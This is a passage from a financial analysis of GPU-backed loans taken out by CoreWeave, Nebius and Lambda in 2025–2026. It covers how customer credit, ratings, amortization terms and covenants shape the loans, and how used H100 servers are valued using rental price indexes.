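| CoreWeave DDTL 3.0 | July 2025 | $2.6 billion | OpenAI, no public rating | — | SOFR + 4.00% | August 2030 |
| CoreWeave DDTL 4.0 | March 2026 | $8.5 billion | One, investment grade | A3 / A (low) | SOFR + 2.25%, or about 5.9% fixed | March 2032 |
| CoreWeave DDTL 5.0 | May 2026 | $3.1 billion | Two, not investment grade | Ba2 / BB+ | SOFR + 4.50% | About 5.5 years |
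| Nebius | July 2026 | $775 million | One, investment grade | — | SOFR + 2.50% | October 2030 |
| CoreWeave DDTL 5.5 | August 2026 | $2.6 billion | Several, on contracts averaging three years | — | SOFR + 5.50% | About 5 years |
| Lambda | August 2026 | $926 million | One, investment grade | Baa2 | SOFR + 3.00% | December 2030 |
| Lambda | October 2026 | $1.0 billion | Two, investment grade | Baa1 / A (low) | 6.78% fixed | — |

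CoreWeave's announcement of DDTL 4.0 describes the customer only as a "leading AI enterprise", but Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, identifies it as Meta. CoreWeave (2026) reports a maturity of approximately 5.5 years for DDTL 5.0, while Cape Fear Advisors reports that repayments end in May 2031, five years after signing.

The floating-rate loans backed by contracts with investment-grade customers cost 225 to 300 basis points over SOFR, and the other floating-rate loans cost 400 to 550. The two ranges do not overlap, even though the loans involve three borrowers and different kinds of lender.

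### How far the customer explains the price

Data Gravity calls CoreWeave's loans an inadvertent "controlled experiment", in which the borrower and hardware stayed roughly the same while the customer and contract changed. But other terms also changed, and some of them affect what lenders charge.

Timing explains little of the difference between DDTL 4.0 and 5.0, since CoreWeave signed them seven weeks apart. CoreWeave took out an earlier loan, DDTL 3.0, in July 2025 to serve OpenAI, and Chowdhry (2025), in *CoreWeave*, reported a price of 400 basis points over SOFR. Lenders charged slightly more for DDTL 5.0 ten months later. If GPU loans had been getting cheaper for everyone, DDTL 5.0 should have cost less than DDTL 3.0.

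CoreWeave guarantees DDTL 5.0 in full but DDTL 4.0 only against "bad acts". A guarantee normally lowers a loan's price, so the price gap between the two loans might have been wider if CoreWeave had given both the same guarantee.

Both loans had contracts running to maturity, so contract length does not distinguish them either. DDTL 5.5 is harder to compare because its contracts last about three years on average, while the loan runs for about five. It cost 100 basis points more than DDTL 5.0, and some of the difference probably pays lenders for the risk that customers will not renew.

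CoreWeave also sold the two loans to different investors. Banks and insurance investors funded DDTL 4.0, while DDTL 5.0 went to a wider market where lenders can trade their shares of the loan. Insurers could buy large amounts of DDTL 4.0 because it had an investment-grade rating, so part of the saving may come from having more buyers. But DDTL 4.0 would not have had that rating without a strong customer.

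The best evidence comes from a single loan, DDTL 2.0 of 2024, whose terms vary by customer. Cape Fear Advisors found that its lenders fund 90 percent of the equipment's cost for investment-grade contracts but 60 percent for weaker ones, and that borrowing against the weaker contracts costs 1,300 basis points over SOFR. The date, the lenders and CoreWeave's guarantee are the same for both groups. The loan as a whole had an effective rate of 11 percent in March 2026, which is below the 13-point margin alone on the weaker contracts, so borrowing against the stronger ones must have cost far less.

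#### CoreWeave's effective rates

An effective rate combines interest with fees and discounts, which the borrower spreads over the life of the debt. For example, CoreWeave recorded $142 million of financing costs on DDTL 4.0. The rates below for DDTL 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0 come from CoreWeave's quarterly report for March (CoreWeave, 2026). The others come from Cape Fear Advisors' reading of CoreWeave's report for September.

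| Debt | First signed | CoreWeave's guarantee | Effective rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDTL 1.0 | 2023 | Yes | 15% |
| DDTL 2.0 | 2024 | Yes | 11% |
| DDTL 2.1 | 2025 | Yes | 9% |
| DDTL 3.0 | 2025 | For one of its two borrowers | 9% |
| DDTL 4.0 | 2026 | Only for "bad acts" | 7% |
| DDTL 5.0 | 2026 | Yes | 9% |
| DDTL 5.5 | 2026 | Yes | 11% |
| Senior unsecured notes | 2025 onward | CoreWeave's own debt | 9–10% |

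The range from 7 to 15 percent overstates the customer's influence. Data Gravity says that DDTL 1.0 also relied on payments from an investment-grade customer, yet it costs more than twice as much as DDTL 4.0. In 2023, lenders had no earlier deals of this kind to compare it with, and CoreWeave was a much smaller company. The two-point gap between DDTL 4.0 and 5.0 better measures how much a strong customer lowered borrowing costs in 2026.

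The rates on CoreWeave's unsecured notes suggest that lenders place little value on the chips themselves. In June 2026 CoreWeave sold dollar notes with no collateral at 9.625 percent, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on €2 Billion Euro Notes and $1.25 Billion Notes* (2026). DDTL 5.0 was backed by servers, customer contracts and CoreWeave's guarantee, but its effective rate was only slightly lower, and DDTL 5.5's was higher. Data Gravity infers from notes sold in 2025 that putting assets in an SPV saves several hundred basis points by itself. The 2026 loans suggest that a saving of that size also requires a customer like Meta.

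### The same pattern at Nebius and Lambda

Nebius and Lambda borrowed at prices much closer to that of DDTL 4.0 than to those of CoreWeave's other loans. Nebius paid 250 basis points over SOFR in July, or roughly 6.8 percent in total by Stanciuc's estimate. The loan was Nebius's first secured one, so the company had no record of repaying similar debt. But the servers were already in place, so there was no risk of late delivery.

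Lambda's August loan cost 50 basis points more than the Nebius loan, although it also served one investment-grade customer and matures only two months later. Lambda first offered investors 375 basis points and cut that to 300 as orders came in. It sold the loan at 99.5 percent of face value, which slightly raises the lenders' return. Some of the gap may be due to the different markets, since a bank group led by MUFG made the Nebius loan, while Lambda sold its loan to a broad set of investors.

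The identity of Lambda's customer may also have mattered. While the sale was under way, Dina (2026) reported in *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor* that the loan would fund a contract with Nvidia. Nvidia is also Lambda's shareholder, chip supplier and largest customer. Nvidia's credit is strong, but a slump in demand for AI computing would hurt both its business and the resale value of Lambda's chips.

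The October loan covered three deployments for two investment-grade customers, and Moody's rated it one notch higher than the August loan. Lambda designed it for insurers, which tend to prefer fixed payments. The loan's 6.78 percent rate is not directly comparable with the 5.9 percent on the fixed part of DDTL 4.0, because market interest rates rose between March and October.

### How a loan can have a higher rating than its borrower

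A rating agency can rate a particular debt separately from the company that arranges it. Moody's considers both how likely a default is and what share of their money lenders would lose in one. Repayment of CoreWeave's unsecured notes depends on the whole business, including its ability to find new customers and refinance its debts. Repayment of DDTL 4.0 depends on fewer things: Meta has to keep paying, someone has to keep the servers running, and the payments have to reach the lenders.

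CoreWeave's and Lambda's announcements report the grades without the agencies' reasons. But CoreWeave's March quarterly report and its announcement of the loan describe several terms of DDTL 4.0 that reduce risks other than the customer's credit:

- The borrower must protect itself against rising interest rates on at least 95 percent of its expected floating-rate debt.
- It must also hedge some of its power costs.
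- It can borrow about $7.5 billion at first, and the last $1 billion only as the equipment reaches stable operation.
- It must hold enough cash to cover about three months of interest, principal, hedging payments and operating costs.

The SPV also keeps Meta's payments from going to CoreWeave's other creditors, provided a court respects the separation. If the contract lasts as long as the loan, lenders do not have to sell used chips to get their money back. Once these terms address the smaller risks, the loan's rating can be much closer to Meta's than to CoreWeave's.

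The customer's credit rating seems to act as an upper limit on the loan's rating, from which the agency subtracts for other risks. Moody's rated Meta's own bonds Aa3 in late 2025, three steps higher than the A3 it gave DDTL 4.0. It gave Lambda's August loan Baa2, two steps below DDTL 4.0, despite Nvidia's strong credit. These grades only partly support Data Gravity's conclusion that Moody's was "effectively rating the counterparty, not the chips". Lenders also charge for the other risks. By Data Gravity's estimate, DDTL 4.0 pays about twice the spread of ordinary corporate debt with a single-A rating.

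A similar structure gets a much lower rating when the customers are weaker. Moody's rated DDTL 5.0 Ba2, five steps below DDTL 4.0 and two steps below investment grade. The agencies also weigh the remaining risks differently. Fitch rated DDTL 5.0 one step higher than Moody's did, and DBRS rated Lambda's October loan one step higher than Moody's did.

### Dependence on one customer and one operator

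The SPV behind DDTL 4.0 has a single customer contract, with Meta, whereas an ordinary company with an A3 rating usually has many customers and can survive the loss of one. If Meta's rating fell, the loan's rating would probably fall too, even if every server worked perfectly. Lambda's October loan spreads this risk over two customers, but a downturn in AI could affect both.

The lenders' dependence on the operator is harder to judge from a credit rating. Meta could be able to pay and still owe nothing for servers that CoreWeave had failed to keep running. The lenders' main protection would be to find another operator before Meta cancelled, and the three-month cash reserve gives them some time to do it. The new operator would need skilled staff, access to the buildings and Meta's acceptance.

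The operator's other debts therefore matter even to lenders who have no claim on the operator. CoreWeave's principal payments due in 2027, including those on its SPVs' loans, rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If CoreWeave could not meet its share of these payments, it might have trouble paying for the staff and leases that the SPV's servers depend on.

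Some lenders avoid part of this risk by providing money only as each cluster of servers goes into service, as Global Data Center Hub reports for Lambda's October loan. Lambda has to cover the cost of delays before that point. The lenders still depend on Lambda to run the clusters while the loan is outstanding.

The agencies did grade the loans lower than the customers, so the objection does not show that the ratings are wrong. But three steps is a fairly small reduction for relying on an operator whose own notes pay 9.625 percent, and it makes sense only if lenders could replace CoreWeave in a few months. The oldest loan in the comparison dates from July 2025, so there has been little time to test the ratings.

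### Borrowers without an investment-grade customer

CoreWeave's 450 to 550 basis points is a good price for a borrower without investment-grade customers. CoreWeave is large and guarantees the loans, and it describes the two customers behind DDTL 5.0 as large companies. Data Gravity reports that small neoclouds without such advantages receive quotes of 800 to 900 basis points over SOFR and must pay 25 to 30 percent of the cost themselves. At July 2026 interest rates, that is about 12 to 13 percent a year. These reported quotes are weaker evidence than CoreWeave's filings because they are not the terms of published loans.

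A four-year contract for 1,024 GPUs at $3.25 an hour each would be worth about $117 million. Data Gravity calculates that a small neocloud would need roughly $30 million of its own cash before it could begin serving the customer. That figure applies the down payment percentage to the value of the contract, but lenders normally apply it to the cost of the equipment. The equipment has to cost less than the contract is worth for the operator to make a profit, so the real sum would probably be smaller. It could still be too much for a young company with a customer ready to sign.

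Borrowers with no binding customer contract can pay more. Fermi, which is developing a data center campus, has only a non-binding letter of intent from a possible tenant. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Fermi's loans against turbines and other power equipment have effective rates of 12.3 to 16.9 percent. Power equipment lasts longer than GPUs and has uses outside AI, so lenders might charge even more for a GPU loan with no customer, or might not make one.

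## How the loan is sized and repaid

A lender that finances GPUs decides how much of the servers' cost to fund and how quickly the borrower must repay it. If the customer contract ends before the borrower has repaid the loan, these two decisions also determine how much the chips must earn from someone else.

### From the cost of the servers to a monthly payment

The advance rate is the share of the equipment's cost that the lender will fund:

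> loan = advance rate × equipment cost

CoreWeave's loans cover 60 to 90 percent of the cost, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and the borrower supplies the rest. This share, called the advance rate, is usually higher when the customer is stronger. Cape Fear Advisors found that DDTL 2.1 funds 90 percent of the cost for one class of contract and 75 percent for another, and reports link those classes to Microsoft and OpenAI. In November 2026 CoreWeave told investors that its next loan would cover more than 90 percent. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) describes a six-year loan for equipment to serve Meta.

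Most GPU loans amortize, meaning the borrower repays the principal in installments. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Data centre financing* (2025) says that loans for AI equipment typically last five years at most, because the hardware may become obsolete. If all the payments are equal, as on most home mortgages, the formula is:

> payment = loan × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the interest rate for each period and n is the number of payments.

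Suppose a cluster of 20,000 GPUs costs $1 billion, including the servers that house them. At an advance rate of 70 percent, the loan is $700 million. If the interest rate is 9 percent a year (0.75 percent a month) and the borrower makes 54 equal monthly payments, each payment is about $15.8 million. The first payment covers $5.25 million of interest and about $10.6 million of principal. As the debt shrinks, more of each payment goes to principal. The borrower still owes about $497 million after 18 months and $265 million after 36, and pays about $154 million of interest in total.

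Lenders also want the cluster to earn more than the payment. They measure the margin with the debt service coverage ratio (DSCR):

> DSCR = cash available for debt payments / payment due

If the customer's payments leave $22.1 million a month after operating costs, the DSCR is 22.1 / 15.8, or about 1.4. The ratio depends on what counts as cash. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for DDTL 5.0 defines "Available Cash" as money received from customers and from interest-rate hedges. It excludes new loans and money from the owners, so the parent cannot raise a weak project's DSCR by sending it cash.

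### How much a contract can support

The contract can limit the loan to less than the advance rate allows. If lenders insist on a DSCR of 1.4, a cluster that earns $22.1 million a month can support payments of about $15.8 million. Those payments repay a loan of about $700 million over 54 months, but only about $496 million, or half the cost of the equipment, over 36 months.

If lenders want a $700 million loan fully repaid within a three-year contract, the operator would need to pay $22.3 million a month, slightly more than the cluster earns. It could put in another $200 million of its own money, charge the customer more, or find lenders who will accept some of the repayment after the contract ends.

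Payments on two of CoreWeave's loans, DDTL 2.0 and 2.1, are tied to the contracts. Every quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors, the borrower must pay the larger of two amounts, one that keeps projected contract cash at 1.4 times the remaining debt service and one that keeps the loan below a set share of the GPUs' depreciated cost. The borrower repaid $1,847 million of DDTL 2.0 in the first half of 2026, which left about $3.2 billion outstanding, and repaid another $394 million in the third quarter.

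Cape Fear Advisors says these payments have repaid the debt faster than a level schedule would, as expected when contracts are shorter than the loan. That seems to conflict with CoreWeave's statement that the customer contracts behind its earlier loans lasted until the debt matured. But a shorter contract does less harm to lenders under this method, because the borrower has to repay faster while the customer is still paying.

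DDTL 3.0, 4.0, 5.0 and 5.5 are instead repaid monthly, on a schedule of percentages agreed at signing. This makes payments more predictable for the borrower and the lenders, but a shorter contract no longer speeds up repayment automatically.

### If the customer leaves before the loan ends

If the customer in the $700 million loan example leaves after 36 months, the operator still owes $265 million, or about $13,300 per GPU, and has 18 payments left. A month has about 730 hours, so 20,000 GPUs provide 14.6 million GPU-hours. To cover the monthly payment of $15.8 million, each GPU must earn about $1.08 an hour after operating costs if new customers rent every hour. If they rent only 80 percent of the hours, it must earn $1.35 for each hour rented.

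The rental price has to be higher than this because the operator also pays for power, space and staff. Data Gravity reports rents of about $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026.

The table shows how the loan terms change the result. All the loans have an interest rate of 9 percent.

| Advance rate | Number of monthly payments | Monthly payment | Owed after 36 months | Needed per GPU-hour from month 37, at full use | Needed at 80% use |
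| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 54 | $20.3 million | $341 million | $1.39 | $1.74 |
| 70% | 54 | $15.8 million | $265 million | $1.08 | $1.35 |
| 60% | 54 | $13.6 million | $227 million | $0.93 | $1.16 |
| 70% | 48 | $17.4 million | $199 million | $1.19 | $1.49 |
| 70% | 36 | $22.3 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A lower advance rate reduces the payment and the remaining debt in proportion. At 60 percent instead of 70, the operator can cover its payments with rents 15 cents an hour lower, but it needs another $100 million upfront.

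Shortening the loan to 48 payments reduces what the operator owes when the customer leaves by a quarter, but each GPU then has to earn 11 cents more an hour because the operator has 12 months to repay the rest instead of 18. The shorter term suits a lender that expects rents to keep falling as the chips age. If rents have already fallen sharply by month 37, the operator is more likely to miss a payment than with the longer term, although the lender is owed less.

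The interest rate matters less than either of these terms. At a rate of 11 percent instead of 9, each of the 54 payments would rise to about $16.5 million, and the GPUs would need to earn about 5 cents more an hour.

### CoreWeave's five-year loan on three-year contracts

DDTL 5.5, the $2.6 billion loan that CoreWeave closed on August 10, 2026, lasts longer than the customer contracts behind it. The contracts average about three years. The loan matures on September 1, 2031, and CoreWeave can draw money through December 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). Bloomberg, which The Energy Mag cites, identified the customers as Anthropic and two trading firms, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading.

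Cape Fear Advisors reports that monthly repayments run from February 2027 to July 2031, which makes 54 payments, as in the example. On each funding date, the lenders provide at most 70 percent of that date's capital spending, so to borrow the full $2.6 billion, CoreWeave would have to buy about $3.7 billion of equipment and pay about $1.1 billion of that itself.

CoreWeave left the repayment percentages out of the public filing, so the remaining debt at any date is an estimate. If CoreWeave borrows the full amount and makes level payments, it will owe about $1 billion after 36 payments, whether the interest rate is 9 or 11 percent. The debt left when the contracts end could be higher if customers start using the servers before February 2027. A three-year contract that began six months before the first repayment would end after 30 payments, with about $1.3 billion outstanding. These estimates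 are based on all the contracts ending together, although some will end earlier than the average and others later.

#### Why lenders accepted the gap

CoreWeave (2026), the borrower, attributes lenders' willingness to their confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia GPUs on its platform. But several terms of the loan would make the gap easier to accept even for a less confident lender.

If the estimate above is right, CoreWeave would still owe roughly 27 percent of the equipment's cost when an average contract ends. The lenders could get their money back even if the next customer paid far less than the first. CoreWeave says shorter contracts often have higher prices, which would also leave more cash in the early years. The customers come from different industries, so trading firms may still want GPUs if an AI developer cuts back, although a general fall in rents would affect every replacement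 contract.

CoreWeave can renew the contracts or rent the capacity to others, subject to conditions in the credit agreement. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*, calls this option the loan's real collateral and says the conditions need to specify, among other things, which GPU generations qualify, what happens if server use falls before the contracts end, and what the lenders can do if no new customer appears.

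CoreWeave also guarantees the loan, but a market in which nobody will rent the SPV's chips would hurt the rest of CoreWeave too. CoreWeave's debt rose by a net $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and Cape Fear Advisors calculates that $17.9 billion of this was borrowed outside its SPVs, either by the parent company or through financing from equipment vendors. Some of the money that CoreWeave puts into the SPV beneath DDTL 5.5 is therefore probably borrowed. That money still protects the DDTL 5.5 lenders, who have the first claim on the SPV's assets, but borrowing it adds to the debts of the company that guarantees their loan.

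#### What lenders charged for it

DDTL 5.5 costs 100 basis points more than DDTL 5.0, which has the same two ratings. Global Data Center Hub interprets this difference as the market's first observable price for the value of GPUs after their contracts end. It argues that DDTL 5.5's more varied customers and slightly shorter loan term should have made it cheaper, so its shorter customer contracts must explain the higher price.

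The loan's sale history makes this reading less certain. Banks first marketed the loan at 425 to 450 basis points over SOFR, no more than DDTL 5.0 cost, even though the contracts were already shorter. Investors then demanded a higher rate. They may have objected to the gap, but they may also have worried about CoreWeave, the guarantor. The Energy Mag reports that CoreWeave lost $740 million in the first quarter and that its net interest expense roughly doubled to $536 million.

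The spread is only part of the cost. The Energy Mag cites reports that the price offered to lenders fell from 99 to 97 cents on the dollar during the sale. A lender that pays 97 cents and is repaid a dollar earns 3 cents on top of the interest. With monthly repayments, the average dollar is outstanding for about two and a half years, so the discount adds more than one percentage point a year. The effective rates, which include such discounts, are 11 percent for DDTL 5.5 and 9 percent for DDTL 5.0, so the full price difference is closer to two points than to one.

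Two extra percentage points would bring lenders about $127 million over the life of a fully drawn loan with level payments. If all of that were compensation for the gap, it would cover an average loss of about 13 percent on the $1 billion still outstanding when the contracts end. The extra 100 basis points alone would cover about 6 percent. Lenders were therefore charging for a moderate risk of loss and were not assuming that the chips would be worthless after three years.

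### Whether the agreement tests the value of the chips

A loan-to-value test compares the debt with the collateral's current value. Suppose the $700 million loan had a loan-to-value limit of 70 percent. If an appraiser valued the servers at $600 million after 18 months, the debt could be no more than $420 million, and the borrower would have to repay $77 million at once. A borrowing base works similarly for a pool of assets. In the European data center facilities that Norton Rose Fulbright describes, the amount available to borrow changes as projects enter, leave or mature.

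DDTL 5.5 appears to have no test of this kind. Data Gravity searched the credit agreement and found none of the terms "appraisal", "residual value", "loan-to-value" or "borrowing base". It concludes that the agreement provides no way to determine what the chips would sell for.

A word search is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the agreement could describe a test of value in other words. Data Gravity did not find "advance rate" either, yet Cape Fear Advisors found that the agreement limits each loan disbursement to 70 percent of capital spending, which is an advance rate.

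The most likely candidate is "GPU Depreciated Amount", a defined term that Data Gravity did find. Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its expected life, so the figure falls on a timetable regardless of market prices. The agreement for DDTL 5.0, signed three months earlier by another CoreWeave SPV, has schedules titled "GPU Depreciation Amount Spreadsheet" and "Amortization Percentage", which suggests that the two sides agreed the figures in advance instead of relying on later appraisals. Data Gravity is probably right that the lenders cannot demand early repayment just because used chips have become cheaper.

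A limit based on depreciated cost is less cautious when the equipment is depreciated more slowly. CoreWeave depreciates its equipment over six years and Nebius over four. After three years, the $1,000 million cluster would have a depreciated cost of $500 million on CoreWeave's schedule and $250 million on Nebius's. The remaining debt of $265 million would be 53% of the depreciated cost on CoreWeave's schedule and 106% on Nebius's.

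Lenders have some reason not to test the loan against the chips' market value. Under such a test, the operator would have to provide cash when chip prices had fallen, which is probably when it could least afford to. The two sides might also disagree about the price, because few used GPUs are sold publicly. But without the test, lenders depend on the repayment schedule to reduce the debt faster than the chips lose value.

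### Full repayment or a final lump sum

Under full amortization, the last scheduled payment brings the debt to zero. Other loans leave a lump sum, often called a balloon, due at the end. If the $700 million loan had a $210 million balloon due in month 54, the monthly payment would fall from $15.8 million to $12.6 million, and the operator would have more cash to spend or pay out to its owners. But after 36 months it would owe $396 million instead of $265 million. The balloon would come to $10,500 per GPU, due when the chips were four and a half years old.

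An operator rarely has enough cash on hand to repay a large balance when a loan ends, so it would have to sell the chips or persuade a new lender to finance them. Old chips may not support a new loan, as an office building usually can. This explains why equipment loans, as Norton Rose Fulbright finds, leave at most a relatively small amount to repay at the end.

Lenders can also ask for equal installments of principal, with interest on top. The SpaceX lease of December 2026 works roughly like this, with one-nineteenth of the financed cost due each quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In the worked example, equal installments would leave $233 million outstanding after 36 months, $32 million less than level payments. But the first monthly payment would be higher, at about $18.2 million, which is harder to meet for an operator that has just started earning revenue from the servers.

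DDTL 5.5 will probably be close to fully repaid by July 2031, since its monthly installments continue almost until maturity. But the installment percentages are unpublished, so some principal could remain until September. DDTL 5.0 has a longer gap between its last installment, in May 2031, and its maturity date, which is November 15 according to Boardroom Alpha's copy of CoreWeave's filing. The extra months could allow for late payments or a final amount.

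### Sweeps, reserves and covenants

A cash sweep requires the borrower to use some or all of its spare cash to repay the loan early. In the example, the cluster earns $22.1 million a month and pays $15.8 million to the lenders, which leaves about $6.3 million. If lenders swept half of this every month, the debt after 36 months would be about $136 million instead of $265 million. To repay that over the remaining 18 months, the operator would need only about $0.55 per GPU-hour at full use. If lenders swept all of the spare cash, the operator would owe less than $7 million when the customer left, but its owners would have received nothing for three years.

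Some sweeps apply to particular receipts instead of spare rent. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Core Scientific, a data center operator, must repay a 364-day loan with any money from new shares, new debt, asset sales or a tenant's termination fee. The spread also rises in three steps, from 350 to 475 basis points, so the company has two reasons to replace the loan quickly.

A cash trap is milder because it does not require the SPV to repay the loan early. After an event named in the agreement, the SPV has to keep its spare cash instead of paying it to the parent. DDTL 3.0 has a cash trap that names OpenAI. Such a clause can keep money in the SPV when the customer is in trouble but still paying its bills.

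A reserve of three months' payments on the $700 million loan would be about $47 million. This would cover only a small part of the $265 million outstanding at month 36, but it could prevent a default while the operator brought in a new customer. The reserve can come from the loan itself. CoreWeave, for example, may use part of the DDTL 5.0 loan to fill the required liquidity account, which gives lenders ready cash but also increases the debt.

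Lenders also protect their income if the borrower repays early. If CoreWeave repays DDTL 5.0 in the first year, it must pay a "make-whole" amount, which broadly compensates lenders for lost interest. The charge is 2 percent of the amount repaid in the second year, 1 percent in the third, and nothing after that. It applies both to voluntary repayment and when lenders demand their money back after a default. An operator that repaid $500 million in the second year to get a cheaper loan would pay a $10 million charge.

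A covenant is a promise about the borrower's conduct or financial health. The SPV behind DDTL 5.5 must keep its DSCR at 1.35 or higher. Testing starts at the end of 2026, or earlier if the lenders' commitments end first, which gives CoreWeave time to install the servers before lenders assess the income from them. At the minimum ratio, cash could fall another 26 percent before falling short of the payments. A breach can therefore lead to negotiation while the borrower is still paying the lenders in full.

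After a contract ends, an operator must earn more to meet the covenant than to make the loan payments. In the worked example, each GPU would need to earn $1.46 an hour at full use, or $1.83 at 80 percent use, to keep the DSCR at 1.35. An operator that earned $1.20 at full use could pay every installment and still breach the covenant.

How much warning the lenders get depends on which months the ratio covers. If it is calculated only from recent income, it could stay above 1.35 until the customer's last day, even if nobody had agreed to rent the servers afterward. A ratio that counted only signed contracts for the coming year would start to fall up to twelve months earlier, while the operator was still collecting rent and had time to look for a new customer.

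## What a used GPU is worth

Three years into the worked example, the operator still owes $265 million on servers that cost $1 billion. The lenders' safety then depends on what the servers are worth. People use four different figures for that value, and the figures can differ by hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Four values for the same servers

| Value | What it measures | The $1,000 million cluster after three years | When a lender needs it |
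| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book value | The purchase price minus depreciation so far | $500 million over a six-year life | When the loan limits debt to a share of depreciated cost |
| Future rent | Expected rent after operating costs, discounted to today | $197 million to $527 million | When the customer contract ends before the loan does |
| Running cluster | What a buyer would pay to take over the machines in place | $500 million to $700 million | When the lenders sell the SPV or the whole installation |
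| Removed servers | What the machines fetch after someone takes them out and tests them | $300 million to $500 million | When the lenders lose the building, or nobody wants the cluster where it stands |

The last two rows use Data Gravity's percentages. It cites secondary-market estimates of 50 to 70 percent of the new price for a running cluster two to three years old, and considers 30 to 50 percent plausible for removed servers in a distressed sale. Buyers also pay less for removed servers because they have to fit racks designed for one building into another.

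The range for future rent depends on how long the chips keep earning. Suppose each of the cluster's 20,000 GPUs earns $1.50 per rented hour after operating costs and is rented 80 percent of the time. Together they bring in about $17.5 million a month. At a discount rate of 1 percent a month, that income is worth $197 million if the chips keep earning for one more year, $372 million for two years and $527 million for three. With only one year left, the rent would not cover the $265 million debt.

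Silicon Data, which sells GPU price data, launched a valuation product in August 2026 that discounts future rent in this way. Data Gravity objects that this measures what a GPU earns for an owner who keeps running it, which may be more than a lender could sell it for.

Data Gravity also argues that the price of removed servers is what matters in a default. Having to sell removed servers is the worst case, and some lenders have arranged to avoid it. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes a $5 billion debt deal that the AI developer xAI signed in June 2025. If xAI defaults, its lenders may take over Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs outside Memphis. They could then rent it to other companies until they have their money back, so they would care first about future rent.

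The price of the removed servers still shows how much room for error a loan has. If they sold for $300 million, the low estimate, the sale would cover the $265 million debt and leave only $35 million for costs. It would not cover the $341 million the operator would owe if the lenders had funded 90 percent of the purchase.

### Book value depends on the accounting life

CoreWeave depreciates its servers evenly over six years. Nebius switched from four years to five in January 2026. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) cites both companies' filings for these figures. Comparisons that still list a four-year life for Nebius's servers, including Data Gravity's from September, are out of date.

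| Accounting life | Yearly cost of $1,000 million of servers | Book value after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six years (CoreWeave) | $167 million | $500 million |
| Five years (Nebius since January 2026) | $200 million | $400 million |
| Four years (Nebius until the end of 2025) | $250 million | $250 million |
| Three years | $333 million | Nothing |

Nebius added a year to its depreciation schedule, which cut its reported annual expense by $50 million for every $1 billion of new servers without bringing in or saving any cash. The $265 million debt in the example would equal 66 percent of the servers' book value on the current schedule, compared with 106 percent on the old one. A lender that bases its loan limit on depreciated cost should therefore fix the schedule in the loan agreement, so that the borrower cannot raise the limit by changing its accounting.

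### What H100s have rented for

The H100, which Nvidia released in September 2022, has the longest price history of the chips backing the large GPU loans. The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes two price series for it. The prices below are in dollars per GPU-hour and come from the firm's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The ranges for one-year contracts cover the middle half of prices.

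| Period | Composite index | One-year contracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2023 | — | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | $2.50–3.10 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
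| April 2026 | — | $2.10–2.70 |

The middle of the one-year range fell by 44 percent, from about $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. It then rose to about $2.40 by April 2026. The composite index fell much further and had not recovered by March.

Some accounts make the fall in rents look steeper by mixing different kinds of prices. Data Gravity says rents fell from about $8 an hour in early 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025, then recovered to $2.35 by March 2026. The two later figures match SemiAnalysis' prices for one-year contracts, which cost $2.50 to $3.10 in early 2024. The $8 price was probably for renting by the hour during a shortage. One-year contract prices fell about 39 percent between early 2024 and October 2025, so a lender that assumed a loss of almost 80 percent would badly undervalue its collateral.

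Other companies' indexes extend the record into the autumn of 2026. Silicon Data's H100 rental index fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025 (Crosley, 2025, *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*). By late May 2026 it had risen to $2.64. Ornn, a trading platform for AI computing, put the price at $3.28 on September 7, 2026, up 22 percent from a month before (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, iNews24). In mid-October, an index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, 2026, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*).

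#### How the indexes differ

The 79-cent gap in October came from measuring different things. Providers can advertise a price that few customers pay, and the advertised sample had only 36 listings, from 34 providers. The main measures work as follows:

- **SemiAnalysis composite.** Each hour, SemiAnalysis averages prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers, giving hyperscalers more weight. It adds survey results on contracts for the H100 only. It rejects implausible jumps and carries old prices forward for a while when a source is missing.
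- **SemiAnalysis one-year contracts.** Each month, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 companies that rent or provide GPUs. It checks the answers against actual transactions, including some that it arranged.
- **Silicon Data.** The company publishes daily prices that it standardizes from cloud providers, data centers and private rentals, according to 杨, in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, an August 2026 article from the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. It also publishes forward prices for up to 36 months.
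- **Ornn.** The platform publishes a settled hourly price for each type of GPU, and its H100 price can move by a fifth or more within a month.

The choice of index can matter even when two indexes end at nearly the same level. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to Silicon Data's products, compares the company's H100 index with Ornn's in late May 2026. Silicon Data's index had risen gently to $2.64, while Ornn's had reached about $3.20 and then dropped to $2.63. A loan that tested the chips' value against Ornn's index could have looked much safer a few weeks earlier.

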